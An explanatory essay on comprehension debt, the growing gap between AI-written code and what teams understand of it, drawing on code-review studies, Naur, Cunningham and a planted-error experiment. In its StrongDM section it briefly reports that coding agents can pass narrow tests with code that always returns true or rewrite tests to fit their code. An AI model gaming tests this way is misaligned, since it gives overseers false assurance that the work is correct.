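# Comprehension debt and rubber-stamp approval of AI output nobody has read

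## What it means to ship work that nobody has read

AI systems now write computer programs, reports, court filings and research papers, often faster than anyone can read them. A person usually still has to accept the finished work, or *artifact*, before it ships or goes on file. Accepting it without understanding it can create *comprehension debt*, the gap between what people understand of an artifact and what they need to understand to change it, fix it or answer for it. It can also be *rubber-stamp approval*, meaning that the person would have approved the artifact almost whatever it contained. Most of the vocabulary comes from software, where teams already routinely approved each other's work in writing.

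The following example is invented, but each step in it is ordinary. An online shop sometimes loses its connection to the company that processes its card payments, and orders fail. A developer asks a *coding agent*, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and carries out software tasks over many steps, to make the shop retry failed payments for an hour. The agent changes six files and writes thirty tests, all of which pass. A colleague approves the change after looking only at the summary and test results. Four months later, another developer extends the retry period from one hour to two days. The tests pass again, but some customers start paying twice. Nobody on the team, including the developer who requested the original change, can explain how it works.

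### How a change gets approved

Programmers who share a program rarely change the main copy directly. Instead, a programmer opens a *pull request*, a set of proposed code changes that waits for approval before it joins the main copy. Colleagues see a *diff*, which shows the lines added and removed, and can comment, request changes, or approve. An approval with no written comment from the reviewer is a *silent approval*.

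Coding agents now open many of these requests. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model working in a loop, reading and writing files, running commands and tests, and looking at the results until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The agent may show its user a *permission prompt*, a question the user must answer before the agent runs a command or changes a file. People can therefore approve the same work at two points, piecemeal while the agent is working and again when the pull request arrives. Permission prompts cover only individual actions, so somebody who clicks "yes" to forty of them may still know very little about the resulting program.

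### The two jobs of code review

*Code review* means reading a colleague's change before it is added to the program. It descends from the inspections that Michael Fagan formalised at IBM in 1976, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. By 2013, lighter reviews that were informal, regular and done through a software tool had largely replaced the meetings. Bacchelli and Bird described the practice at Microsoft that year in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic.

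Finding defects was the top reason for doing reviews for 44% of the programmers, yet only 14% of the review comments concerned defects, and most of those pointed to small slips in logic. All but one of the interviewees brought up learning, although the interviewers had not planned to ask about it. Code review therefore serves two purposes, finding defects and spreading knowledge of the program among the people who maintain it. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists more benefits, but several of the additions (team awareness, shared ownership, a record of the reasons for each change) are forms of spreading knowledge.

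The jobs on this list depend on each other. Programmers in the Microsoft survey said that finding defects takes more understanding of a change than any other aim of review. Reviewers who already knew the files wrote deeper comments, and wrote them faster. In the study, people reviewed other people's code with no AI involved, and they rarely caught deep design errors. A fair comparison would measure today's reviews against that record rather than against an ideal reviewer.

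Monperrus thinks AI has broken the arrangement anyway. On this account, reviewers approve agent-written code because it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort, so their approval gives only an appearance of assurance. Monperrus would hand routine review to an independent agent and keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named human must bear legal responsibility. The paper is an argument from existing work, with no new measurements, and it is much more persuasive about defects than about knowledge. It proposes spreading knowledge through explanations that agents generate on demand, but an explanation teaches nobody anything until somebody reads it. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, similarly worries that generated documentation can look like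 understanding and so make the lack of understanding harder to detect.

### Where the words come from

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined *vibe coding* in a post on X on February 2, 2025. O'Toole copied the post to a mailing list for word researchers a month later (*Word*, 2025). Karpathy described talking to an AI coding tool, accepting every change, pasting error messages back in without comment and letting the program grow beyond what he could easily understand. He was writing about throwaway weekend projects when he said, "I don't read the diffs anymore".

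People soon used "vibe coding" to mean nearly all programming with AI. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, objects because many programmers now have a model write all their code but still review it and care about its structure. Fowler calls that *agentic programming* and keeps "vibe coding" for when people ignore the code. The narrow sense is the useful one, in which someone has an AI write software and accepts it based on how it behaves, without reading the code.

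It is hard to say how much of the world's code AI now writes. Press reports often put it at 41%. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, traces that number to the entrepreneur Emad Mostaque, who took GitHub's figure for code accepted by users of its Copilot assistant and extended it to all code. Adoption is easier to measure. Dubach cites a figure of 90% from the 2025 report by DORA, a research programme on how companies build software. But a developer who uses AI for one function a week counts towards that figure as much as one who has stopped typing code.

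The term *comprehension debt* also dates from 2025. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits it to Jason Gorman, founder of the software firm Codemanship. Gorman defined it in a post published by November 4, 2025, when jduncan (2025) quoted the definition in *Comprehension Debt*: the debt arises "when teams produce code faster than they can understand it". Gorman meant the hours a team must eventually spend understanding code before it can safely change that code.

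A passage that Willison (2025) posted in October 2025 already used the term *cognitive debt* for AI-assisted programming, in a complaint about people who submit pull requests after only skimming "their own" code. The term caught on after Storey published a blog post about it on February 9, 2026. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) collected 76 sources on the subject, mostly articles by working programmers, and found more from March 2026 than from any other month. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026), an essay published that March, treats comprehension debt and cognitive debt as two names for the same thing.

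"Comprehension debt" and "cognitive debt" are not quite synonyms, because authors use "cognitive debt" in incompatible ways. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) distinguish the main meanings in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Some researchers use the term for a decline in a person's mental engagement or skill, as in a well-known brain-recording study of people writing essays with ChatGPT. Storey uses it for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. A focus group of 22 people used it for the risk an organization runs when it takes responsibility for parts of a system it does not fully understand. A skilled programmer can have comprehension debt about one program without losing any skill, so loss of skill needs its own label wherever it comes up.

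### Technical, intent and comprehension debt

Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor to software in 1992 to describe teams that ship immature code for speed and face extra work later. *Technical debt* is the future work that shortcuts in design or quality leave in the code itself. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2025) compares the principal to the work of cleaning up the code, and the interest to the extra effort that every later change takes until somebody does that work. If the shop's agent had pasted the same retry logic into three files, that would be technical debt, and a programmer could find it by looking at the code.

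In Storey's scheme, *intent debt* is missing or outdated documentation of the goals and constraints that explain why a system is the way it is. Comprehension debt is a gap in people's understanding of the system.

Code can have little technical debt and still leave a team with comprehension debt. Suppose the shop's agent did excellent work. The retry code sits in one tidy, well-named file. To avoid charging anyone twice, it attaches the same label to every attempt at the same payment, so that the payment company recognises repeats and ignores them. But the labels expire after 24 hours, so retrying for an hour was safe, while retrying for two days risked charging customers twice. The tests missed this because they ran against a stand-in for the payment company whose labels never expired. The code has hardly any technical debt, and a one-line note about the 24-hour limit would have reduced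 the intent debt. The comprehension debt is that nobody on the team knew about the labels. Anyone who had known about them and their expiry would have questioned the second change.

Ahmad points out that comprehension debt can build up even when code quality is high and tests pass. Osmani adds that more tests only partly help, because nobody can write a test for behaviour that nobody thought to specify.

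The real case that most people cite comes from a course Storey taught, in which student teams built software products. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system fitted together. The case is a good illustration but weak evidence, because it concerns only one team, nobody measured what its members knew, and Storey allows that the code may have been messy as well.

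Definitions of comprehension debt also differ in a way that affects how to measure it. Osmani compares all the code in a system with the amount that any human genuinely understands. By that standard, every large old program was deep in debt long before AI. Tavantzis and colleagues instead compare the understanding a person or team has with the understanding their work requires, which is close to the definition at the start of this section. By their standard, a toy project built in a weekend may carry no debt even if nobody has ever opened its files. The amount of AI use is a poor guide to the debt under either definition. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that a heavy user who checks, explains and maintains the output can have little debt, while a single opaque component can create a large one if it is critical.

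Authors also disagree about whether people take on comprehension debt knowingly. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports teams that deliberately put off understanding the code because it ran and they wanted to keep moving. Osmani thinks the debt usually grows without any such decision, through hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and another request was waiting. Both probably happen, but the debt metaphor suits the deliberate case better, since borrowers normally know they have taken out a loan.

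### Unread, not understood, waved through

Complaints about unread AI output tend to merge not reading, reading without understanding, and approving without attention. Each can occur without the others.

Karpathy does not read the code in his weekend projects. People who do not read code may still check it rigorously in other ways, such as by trying to break the running program. Some practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues use "verification debt" for what builds up when people approve diffs they have not fully read.

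Reading work without understanding it is an older and more respectable practice than not reading it at all. One Microsoft programmer told Bacchelli and Bird that unfamiliar code takes much longer to review, "but even then understanding isn't very deep". Other people can't tell such a reviewer from one who understood everything unless they ask questions. A *comprehension audit* does this formally, through an independent oral examination of whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it.

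An expert who knows the program thoroughly can still approve requests without attention when there are thirty to clear on a Friday afternoon. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar requests for approval. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking, and it can affect a fresh reviewer on the first request of the day. Either can lead to a rubber stamp. A silent approval does not prove that one occurred, because a careful reader who found nothing wrong may also write nothing. Whether an approval is a rubber stamp depends on what the reviewer would have done with different content, so the direct test is to change the content, for example by planting a fault, and see whether the reviewer still approves it.

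### Legacy code, and code that nobody ever understood

Programmers worked with code they did not understand long before AI. They inherited *legacy code*, old programs still in use whose authors had often left. They also relied on libraries they had never studied and copied answers from the website Stack Overflow. Storey says that cognitive debt is not new and that no large system ever fit in one person's head, but that the gap in understanding can now grow faster and is harder to notice. Steve Krouse, a programmer quoted by Willison (2025), calls vibe code legacy code from the start, at least for anyone who has to maintain it.

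The comparison holds for the person who inherits the code, but not for where that person can go for help. Someone who writes code by hand, even bad code, builds at least a partial picture of how it works. When that author leaves a company, some of the picture survives in notes, messages and colleagues' memories, and sometimes the author will still answer questions. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues contrasts this with an AI coding session, whose knowledge is gone when the session ends. That slightly overstates the loss, because a team can save the transcript. But a transcript holds only the reasons that somebody typed or the model wrote out, and a person still has to read it.

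Code review also relied on that author. Reviewers at Microsoft said that when they couldn't follow a change, they went to talk to the person who wrote it 20% to 40% of the time. At the shop, the person to ask would be the developer who requested the retries and never learned how they worked.

Teams in this position increasingly ask the AI. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* described giving the model a bug that people could not understand, asking it for a repair and then running the regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works. The study describes this as bypassing the debt without repaying it, and Krouse compares it to paying off one credit card with another. This can keep working as long as the agent finds the fault and the tests would expose a bad repair, but at the shop the tests had already passed twice.

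## Why understanding falls behind, and when not reading is reasonable

Most writers on comprehension debt start from *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985), which argues that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up while they work, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. If Naur is right, a team that receives finished code from an agent gets the code without the more important knowledge.

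### What the builders of a program know

Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, called this knowledge a *theory*, in a sense borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with a theory of their program can say which part of it deals with which part of the outside world, and why each part is the way it is. They can also see how a requested change resembles something the program already does, and therefore where the change belongs.

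Naur's best evidence is a story about two teams and a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Group A had built one that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer, and A gave them the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. When B proposed ways to add the new features, A's members saw instantly that in several major cases B had ignored facilities the compiler already had and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. The documentation discussed those facilities at length, and A could suggest simple alternatives that used them. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but that later additions had made it useless.

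Naur's other case was a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who installed it had worked with it since its design. They diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites that ran the system had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but regularly got stuck on problems that the installers easily solved.

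Naur therefore called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. The program dies when that team breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results, and the death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. The online shop's payment retry code is different because nobody ever had its theory, so in Naur's terms it ran for four months without ever being alive.

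Naur called it "strictly impossible" to revive a dead program from its documentation alone. He allowed that new programmers usually know something of what the old team thought, so revival is possible but costly, and they may end up with a theory that does not quite match the code. He usually advised throwing the old code away and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

Naur's two cases, which he either lived through or heard about first-hand, support the claim that code and good documentation may fail to give even capable, motivated people what they need, but they cannot support "strictly impossible". His argument for that stronger claim was that nobody can reduce the recognition of similarities to rules, any more than they can write down criteria for recognising a face. That was a good example in 1985, but software now recognises faces although nobody wrote the criteria down, and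 a language model may pick up a program's structure from its text in much the same way. Even if a model did this perfectly, though, the team would understand the program no better, and Naur was asking what the people in charge of the program know.

### What Cunningham meant by debt

The debt metaphor was originally closer to Naur's idea than its later use suggests. Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, described a small team that made software for managing short-term investments. Every member kept at least a general knowledge of all the source code, about four megabytes. The team grew the product from a working prototype and rewrote the mature parts many times. Cunningham wrote that shipping first-time code meant going into debt, which a prompt rewrite repaid. Too much immature code would make the program "unmasterable" and leave each programmer knowing only one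 part of it.

In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham describes the debt as the gap between what the programmers had come to understand and what the program reflected. Many people had taken the metaphor as permission to write poor code and clean it up afterwards, and he rejects that reading.

Comprehension debt is the reverse of the technical debt that Cunningham described. His programmers knew things that their code did not yet reflect, and they could fix that by rewriting the code. Programmers who use agents have code that contains decisions they know nothing about, so they have to study the code to catch up.

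Storey's three-debt model combines the ideas of Naur and Cunningham. In this model, a software system consists of recorded goals, code, and people's shared understanding, which is Naur's theory. Debt can build up in each, and each kind adds to the others. When nobody has recorded the reasons for a design, newcomers cannot form an accurate picture of it. People without an accurate picture make poor changes, and the resulting messy code is even harder to understand. They also cannot write down reasons they never knew. These links are plausible, but Storey does not estimate their strength.

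Naur thought that nobody could express the theory of a program at all, but Storey wants teams to record their decisions as they make them, because recovering the reasons later is hard and sometimes impossible. The shop example gives some support to both views. A one-line note about the 24-hour limit might have prevented the double charges, but whoever wrote the notes would have had to guess which facts about the code a future change would depend on.

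The debt metaphor fails in a few ways. No lender records the balance of comprehension debt, so a company cannot look up how much it has or how much extra work it is causing. The debt may also never fall due. If the shop had dropped its retry feature after four months without touching it, not reading the code would have saved time and caused no later work. And the developer who skips the reading is often not the one who has to deal with the consequences. Fowler warns in *Technical Debt* that the comparison often misleads people even about ordinary technical debt, since sacrificing quality slows a team down within weeks rather than months. Comprehension debt behaves more like an uninsured risk, because most of it does no harm and a small part that nobody can identify in advance does a great deal.

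### The unread pile

Suppose five people each read 300 lines of code a day with care, while their agents write a total of 6,000. The team reads 1,500 lines, so 4,500 go unread every day. After 20 working days, 90,000 lines are unread. Reading them at 300 lines an hour would take 300 hours. At an hour each per day, the five people would need 60 working days to catch up, even if the agents wrote nothing in the meantime.

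These numbers are illustrative, but studies of code review give them some support. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) and found that individual reviewers who covered 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in the code. It also found that speed mattered even after allowing for the developers' ability.

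AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* covers a study of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, which was completed in 2006. It recommends reviewing at most 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes at a time, and treats anything above 1,000 lines an hour as not really looking at the code. Conley, summarising the same study, adds that reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects than average in 87% of cases. The company that sold the review software did the analysis, which calls for some caution, although it had no obvious reason to tell people to review less at a time. The reviews covered 3.2 million lines, or 1,280 per review on average. A few enormous reviews may inflate that average, but it is over three times the maximum the study recommends, so plenty of human-written code probably passed review without careful reading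 too.

As for hours, *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) surveyed people who write software for scientific research, and 84% of them spent up to five hours a week on review. An hour a day is therefore a reasonable figure, perhaps a generous one. The result is sensitive to it, as these variations show, all with five people and 6,000 new lines a day:

| Careful reading per person per day | Team reads per day | Unread per day | Unread after 20 days |
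| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour at 200 lines an hour | 1,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 hour at 300 lines an hour | 1,500 | 4,500 | 90,000 |
| 2 hours at 400 lines an hour | 4,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 hours at 300 lines an hour | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |

The team could keep up if everyone spent half of each day reading. Few people would want that job, and the studies of attention suggest that they would read much less effectively in the fourth hour than in the first.

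Forgetting makes things worse. Suppose the team loses 1% of what it knows each working day (the rate is a guess), because people forget and because agents rewrite code that somebody once understood. Once the team knows 150,000 lines, it loses 1,500 a day, which is as many as it reads, so at this pace it can never know more than 150,000.

When people typed all the code, understanding mostly kept up without special effort. Osmani points out in his March essay that senior engineers could once review code faster than junior engineers could write it, and that agents have reversed this. Writing code by hand also gave its author some understanding of it.

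The simplest remedy is to produce less. A developer whom Willison (2026) quoted in March advised people to limit how much code they generate each day to what they can review. Storey suggested that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. For the team in the example, either rule would mean giving up three quarters of the agents' output. Schuster (2026), in *Design for Understandability*, a talk first given at Google, proposes making code easier to understand, partly through *design by contract*, in which programmers state what each piece of a program needs and guarantees. A reader can then rely on that statement without reading the code inside. To keep up without skipping any code, the team would have to read 1,200 lines an hour, which is faster than the speed at which the Cisco study assumes nobody is looking at the code.

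Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, uses much the same arithmetic to doubt that AI can speed up careful programmers much. An hour of proper review covers at most 400 lines, and most people can probably manage two such hours a day, so the realistic limit is under 1,000 lines a day, including tests and configuration files. That limit slows programmers down only if people insist on reading everything, and a company can accept every step of Depierre's argument and still decide to stop reading.

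The model also treats all lines as equal, which Naur would have rejected. Someone who has read the right tenth of a program may understand it better than someone who has read a random half. Of the 90,000 unread lines, only those that somebody will later need to understand are comprehension debt.

### When reading a single change pays

Nobody sits down to read 90,000 lines. A programmer decides about one pull request at a time, and the simplest account of that decision is that reading pays if

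p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the change contains a serious fault, *d* is the chance that reading finds it, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* is the cost of reading. Take *c* as $100, roughly an hour of a programmer's time, and *L* as $20,000. For *d*, Kemerer and Paulk's "more than half" suggests about 0.5. Coding Horror's *Code Reviews* quotes a similar average of 60% for formal code inspections, from Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete*. Both figures cover defects of every size. Serious faults that have already got past the tests are probably harder to see, so 0.5 is on the generous side.

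If 2% of changes contain a serious fault, reading one is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $200, so the programmer should spend the $100 it costs to read it. If better agents bring the rate down to 0.5%, reading is worth only $50 and the programmer should skip it. At 1%, the value of reading equals its cost. A programmer who stops reading because the agents have improved may therefore have calculated correctly.

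The company can still end up with more accidents. Suppose it used to ship 100 changes a month at the 2% rate and read them all. Two had serious faults, and reading caught one of them. Now it ships 1,000 a month at the 0.5% rate and reads none, so five faults escape instead of one. Reading everything again would cost $100,000 and prevent only $50,000 of damage. But reading and accidents together used to cost $30,000 a month, and accidents alone now cost $100,000, so the 900 extra changes have to bring in about $78 each to make up the difference. They may well do so, but the customers who suffer the faults may not be the ones who benefit from the new features.

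The break-even rate depends on whose losses *L* includes. If the company bears only $4,000 of each $20,000 accident and its customers bear the rest, its break-even rate rises from 1% to 5%, and it will skip some changes that would be worth reading if everyone's losses were counted. *L* also varies widely between changes. Where a fault could cost $200,000, reading is worthwhile at any rate above 0.1%. The inequality therefore justifies reading some changes and skipping others, provided somebody can identify the dangerous ones without reading them. The shop's dangerous change only lengthened a retry period, and it must have looked like one of the safest of the week.

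The inequality also has no term for what the reader learns. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews and found that 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior. Fixing them made the code easier to understand and change. The shop's original retry code was correct for the one-hour period it was written for, so the inequality assigns no value to reading it. Yet someone who had read it and learned about the expiring labels could have stopped the second change.

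Adding a term *K* for the value of that knowledge gives

p × d × L + K > c

At the 0.5% rate, reading the change costs $50 more than it saves before counting *K*, so reading is worthwhile if it also saves somebody a little over half an hour later. That seems a modest requirement. Osmani makes a similar point about emergencies, when code that nobody can explain makes every repair expensive. But the person who reads bears the $100 cost today, and *K* usually goes to whoever has to deal with the code next year, so individuals will tend to read less than would be good for the team.

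Skipping one change also makes it more reasonable to skip the next. Reviewers at Microsoft who already knew the files worked faster and left deeper comments, so a programmer who has skipped fifty changes will read the fifty-first slowly and badly. If that doubles *c* and halves *d*, the break-even rate rises from 1% to 4%. Changes with a 2% fault rate were worth reading at the start but no longer are, even though the agent has not improved. A team can stop reading through a series of individually reasonable decisions, and it may not notice. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who accepted AI output with little scrutiny grew more confident even when the AI was wrong, and overconfident people will underestimate *p*.

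### Borrowing on purpose

Haldar argues in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* that the word "debt" biases the discussion. People take out mortgages to live in houses decades before they could pay cash, and finance people call borrowing *leverage* because it multiplies gains as well as losses. A startup racing to find a product that customers want should take on technical debt, and Haldar sees no reason to treat gaps in understanding differently. The useful questions are how much risk a team is taking and whether the team knows it.

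That is a fair correction to writers who treat every unread line as a failure. It fits a startup particularly well, since most of its code will soon be gone. But "whether it knows" is hard to establish, because a team has only hunches about its comprehension debt and can't look it up like a mortgage balance.

Haldar's stronger argument is about abstraction, which lets people use a thing without knowing how it works underneath. Nobody who builds an app also keeps the operating system and the processor in mind. A theory of a program has to fit in a human head, so people can form one only by forgetting the lower levels. On this view, Naur's position can require people to understand only the right level for the decision at hand, not everything.

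The shop example shows when an abstraction deserves that trust. If the retry code had rejected any period longer than 24 hours, the second developer could safely have worked without knowing about labels. Instead, it accepted two days without a warning, and nothing at the higher level indicated that the developer needed to know about the level below.

Compilers are the usual example of tools people can safely trust. Hardly anyone reads the machine instructions a compiler produces, and nobody considers that negligent. Haldar concedes that in most cases agents are not compilers yet, and that people still have to catch their mistakes. Haldar, following Lisanne Bainbridge's work on automation, thinks people do this badly. But Haldar believes that for some kinds of app, the specification has already become the real source and the code a by-product.

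People disagree about what makes compilers different. Osmani (2026) says in *The Code Nobody Reads* that nobody can certify an AI model the way they certified older code generators, because it does not reliably give the same answer twice. The title of a September 2026 post by Schuster, "Specifications, Not Determinism: Why LLMs Are Not Compilers", gives a different explanation, which seems more accurate. A compiler that chose at random among correct translations would still be usable, while a model that turned "retry for two days" into the same double-charging code every time would be consistent but wrong. A programming language's definition specifies what each program has to do, which provides a standard for judging the compiler's output. The English sentence that a developer gives an agent leaves most of this unspecified. Compilers also have many users who find and report their faults,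 while nobody outside the shop was running its retry code.

Eisele (2026) argues in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* that work with agents needs enough specification for somebody to check whether the result is correct. That may be a lot. Osmani observes in the March essay that two engineers who follow the same specification will build systems that behave differently in many small ways, and that a specification detailed enough to prevent this is more or less the program itself.

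### Teams that forbid human review

A few teams prohibit human review of AI-written code. StrongDM, whose software controls access to company systems, set up a three-person AI team in July 2025. McCarthy (2026) published the team's rules the following February in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. One rule bars people from writing code, and the next reads "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

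McCarthy, a co-founder of the company, explains that the team replaced reading the code with *scenarios*, which follow a user through a whole task. Ordinary tests were not enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test with code that always returned "true", or could rewrite the test to suit the code. The team often kept the scenarios where the coding agents could not see them. An AI model helps judge the results, and the team tracks the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The software runs against working copies of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs, so the team can try thousands of scenarios an hour.

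This system of checks is serious and expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement. At $100 an hour, that sum would buy ten hours of careful reading, or about 3,000 lines. Not all of the money goes to checking, but a team that replaces reading this way still pays a version of *c*.

The copies of outside services are also where the shop went wrong, because its tests ran against a stand-in for the payment company whose labels never expired. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026), Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, says he understood that agents built the copies from each service's public documentation. A copy built that way would expire labels after 24 hours only if the documentation included the limit and the agent reproduced it.

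Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and judges it. A person who tests a colleague's code brings different assumptions to it, and much of the value of testing comes from that difference. Suppose a change has a 2% chance of a serious fault. An AI reviewer that catches half of such faults lowers the chance to 1%, which is the break-even point for human reading under the inequality. But if the reviewer has the same blind spots as the AI author and catches none of the faults that matter, the chance is still 2% and reading is still worth twice the effort, though the team has seen a clean report and believes otherwise. A different company's model might share fewer blind spots, and teams can measure how many fewer by planting faults.

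The Stanford piece accepts that agents may well write better code than people do. Its main concern is that when such code fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. Neither McCarthy nor Willison gives a failure rate, so it is hard to say how often that would happen. Their accounts do show that three people following these rules could have working demonstrations within three months.

Like StrongDM, Tessl (2026), which sells tools for checking agent-written code, ships code that nobody has read. It says it sends 65% to 70% of its own pull requests through an automated system, and that no human has looked at 95% of the code the system ships. Tessl's *Dark Factory*, a reference page on such systems, describes them as real for a handful of tiny elite teams but contested as a general model. *Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026) describes a one-person version. Martin does not think it is safe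 to stop reading code, but works under the rule "I will not read a line of this code" to find out which tests, guardrails and monitoring would have to replace reading.

### Making the code again, or the understanding

StrongDM also released a program called Attractor without any code. Willison says the release consists of three documents that specify the software in meticulous detail, which users give to a coding agent of their choice. If anyone can regenerate the code from these documents, there seems to be little reason to study any particular copy.

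Naur similarly recommended discarding the text of a dead program and starting again, but with a new team of people, who would build a theory as they solved the problem. When an agent starts again, people know as little about the program as before. Storey suggests having an agent rebuild a feature with different tests or a different design to help people recover their understanding, which could work if they take part in the choices. Replacing software that is already in use is also risky, because customers come to rely on behaviour that nobody specified, and a new version may change it without anyone noticing.

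In *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable*, Phoenix (2026) accepts Osmani's account of the gap but not the remedy of understanding more. Phoenix proposes leaving the code alone and regenerating the understanding when needed. If an AI can explain any piece of code cheaply on demand, Phoenix argues, the team hardly has a debt, because it can refinance at zero interest.

For many everyday questions, asking an AI tool when the question comes up is probably fine, and it would be foolish to memorise what the tool can explain in ten seconds. However, somebody still has to check the explanation. If an AI tool tells the shop's developer that a two-day retry period is safe, the developer is no better placed to judge that answer than to judge the code. Explanations are more useful when they point to something outside the code, such as "The payment company's labels expire after 24 hours", which anyone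 can look up in a minute.

A harder problem is that an explanation on demand is given only when somebody asks for it. The shop's second developer had no reason to ask about labels. A colleague who knew the code would have raised the matter unprompted, which is much of what Naur meant by having a theory. An agent could also give the warning unprompted before making the change, but then the team depends on the agent to detect the problem.

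### Osmani's change of advice

Addy Osmani, an influential writer, shifted position on this question within a few months. In March 2026, Osmani cited an experiment in which programmers who used AI understood less of what they had built, argued that neither tests nor specifications could replace understanding, and concluded, "The comprehension work is the job." By the end of September, Osmani was advising in *The Code Nobody Reads* that people do not need to read all the code. Under this advice, every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but agents can do part or nearly all of the review. Osmani helps build a tool that writes code, and discloses this interest.

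The two essays differ less than they seem to. In the March essay, Osmani already denied that reviewed code is understood code, so reading alone was not enough even then. The main change is that Osmani now trusts other checks more. In March, Osmani saw a hard limit to what they could do. In September, Osmani expects line-by-line reading to fade in every industry as each finds other grounds for trust. This view draws on experience, but at a workplace that is unusually good at such checks, where automated review covers nearly every change.

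Osmani says the pace will depend on how hard it is to check work that nobody read and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. This is a better guide than the inequality alone because it covers the alternatives to reading as well as the damage. A badly placed button is easy to check and undo. The shop's second change is hard to check, because a realistic test would have had to run against the payment company's real system for more than a day, and hard to undo, because refunding a double charge does not reverse the overdraft it caused.

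Neither cost includes what people learn from reading. Osmani recognizes this, and argues that a machine that catches bugs would replace only part of what review did, because few of the comments in the Microsoft study concerned defects. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, suggests that teams may have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. If so, they could spread knowledge in other ways, such as the walkthroughs Storey recommends, in which developers explain code they did not write, though these take hours too. A team that stops reading and spends none of the saved time on sharing knowledge is treating *K* as zero, probably without having discussed it.

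## Experiments on whether people understand what they had AI write

To estimate *K*, the value of what people learn from a change, we need to know how much understanding they lose when an AI writes the code. Until recently there was almost no evidence on this. Oertel and colleagues examined a review of 95 experiments on how people understand code and found none that tested people on code they had produced themselves. Researchers had mostly assumed that whoever produced a program understood it, which was reasonable when people wrote the code themselves.

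### A hunt for planted errors

In November 2026, Oertel and colleagues published an experiment that compares code people wrote by hand, code they wrote with an AI chat, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers with at least basic skills in the programming language Java. Everyone worked with all three kinds of code, in what researchers call a *crossover* design, so a few strong programmers could not tilt the result by landing in the same group. Each session went as follows:

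1. The participant read the description of a small programming task. Once they felt ready to start, the experimenter told them to write the program by hand, to write it with the AI chat, or to skip it.
2. This happened three times, with a different task and a different instruction each time. Where there was a program to write, the participant kept at it until it passed tests that the experimenter had held back.
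3. The participant rated how well they understood each description and each program they had produced.
4. The experimenter planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs. A ready-made solution to the skipped task contained five.
5. The participant searched all three programs for errors against the clock, with no AI or other help.
6. For each error they had marked, the participant said whether they had remembered the original code or had worked it out.

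The tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices for different types of customer. The planted errors were small, such as a number off by one, a reversed condition or a minus in place of a plus, and none of them stopped the code from compiling. The researchers rotated the tasks among the experimental conditions so that an easy task could not favour one condition. They told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency and did not mention the error hunt, because people who expected it might have studied their code unusually closely.

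| | Self-written | AI-assisted | Unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average programming time | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | none |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the hunt | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Finds that came from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | none to remember |
| Wrong markings | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

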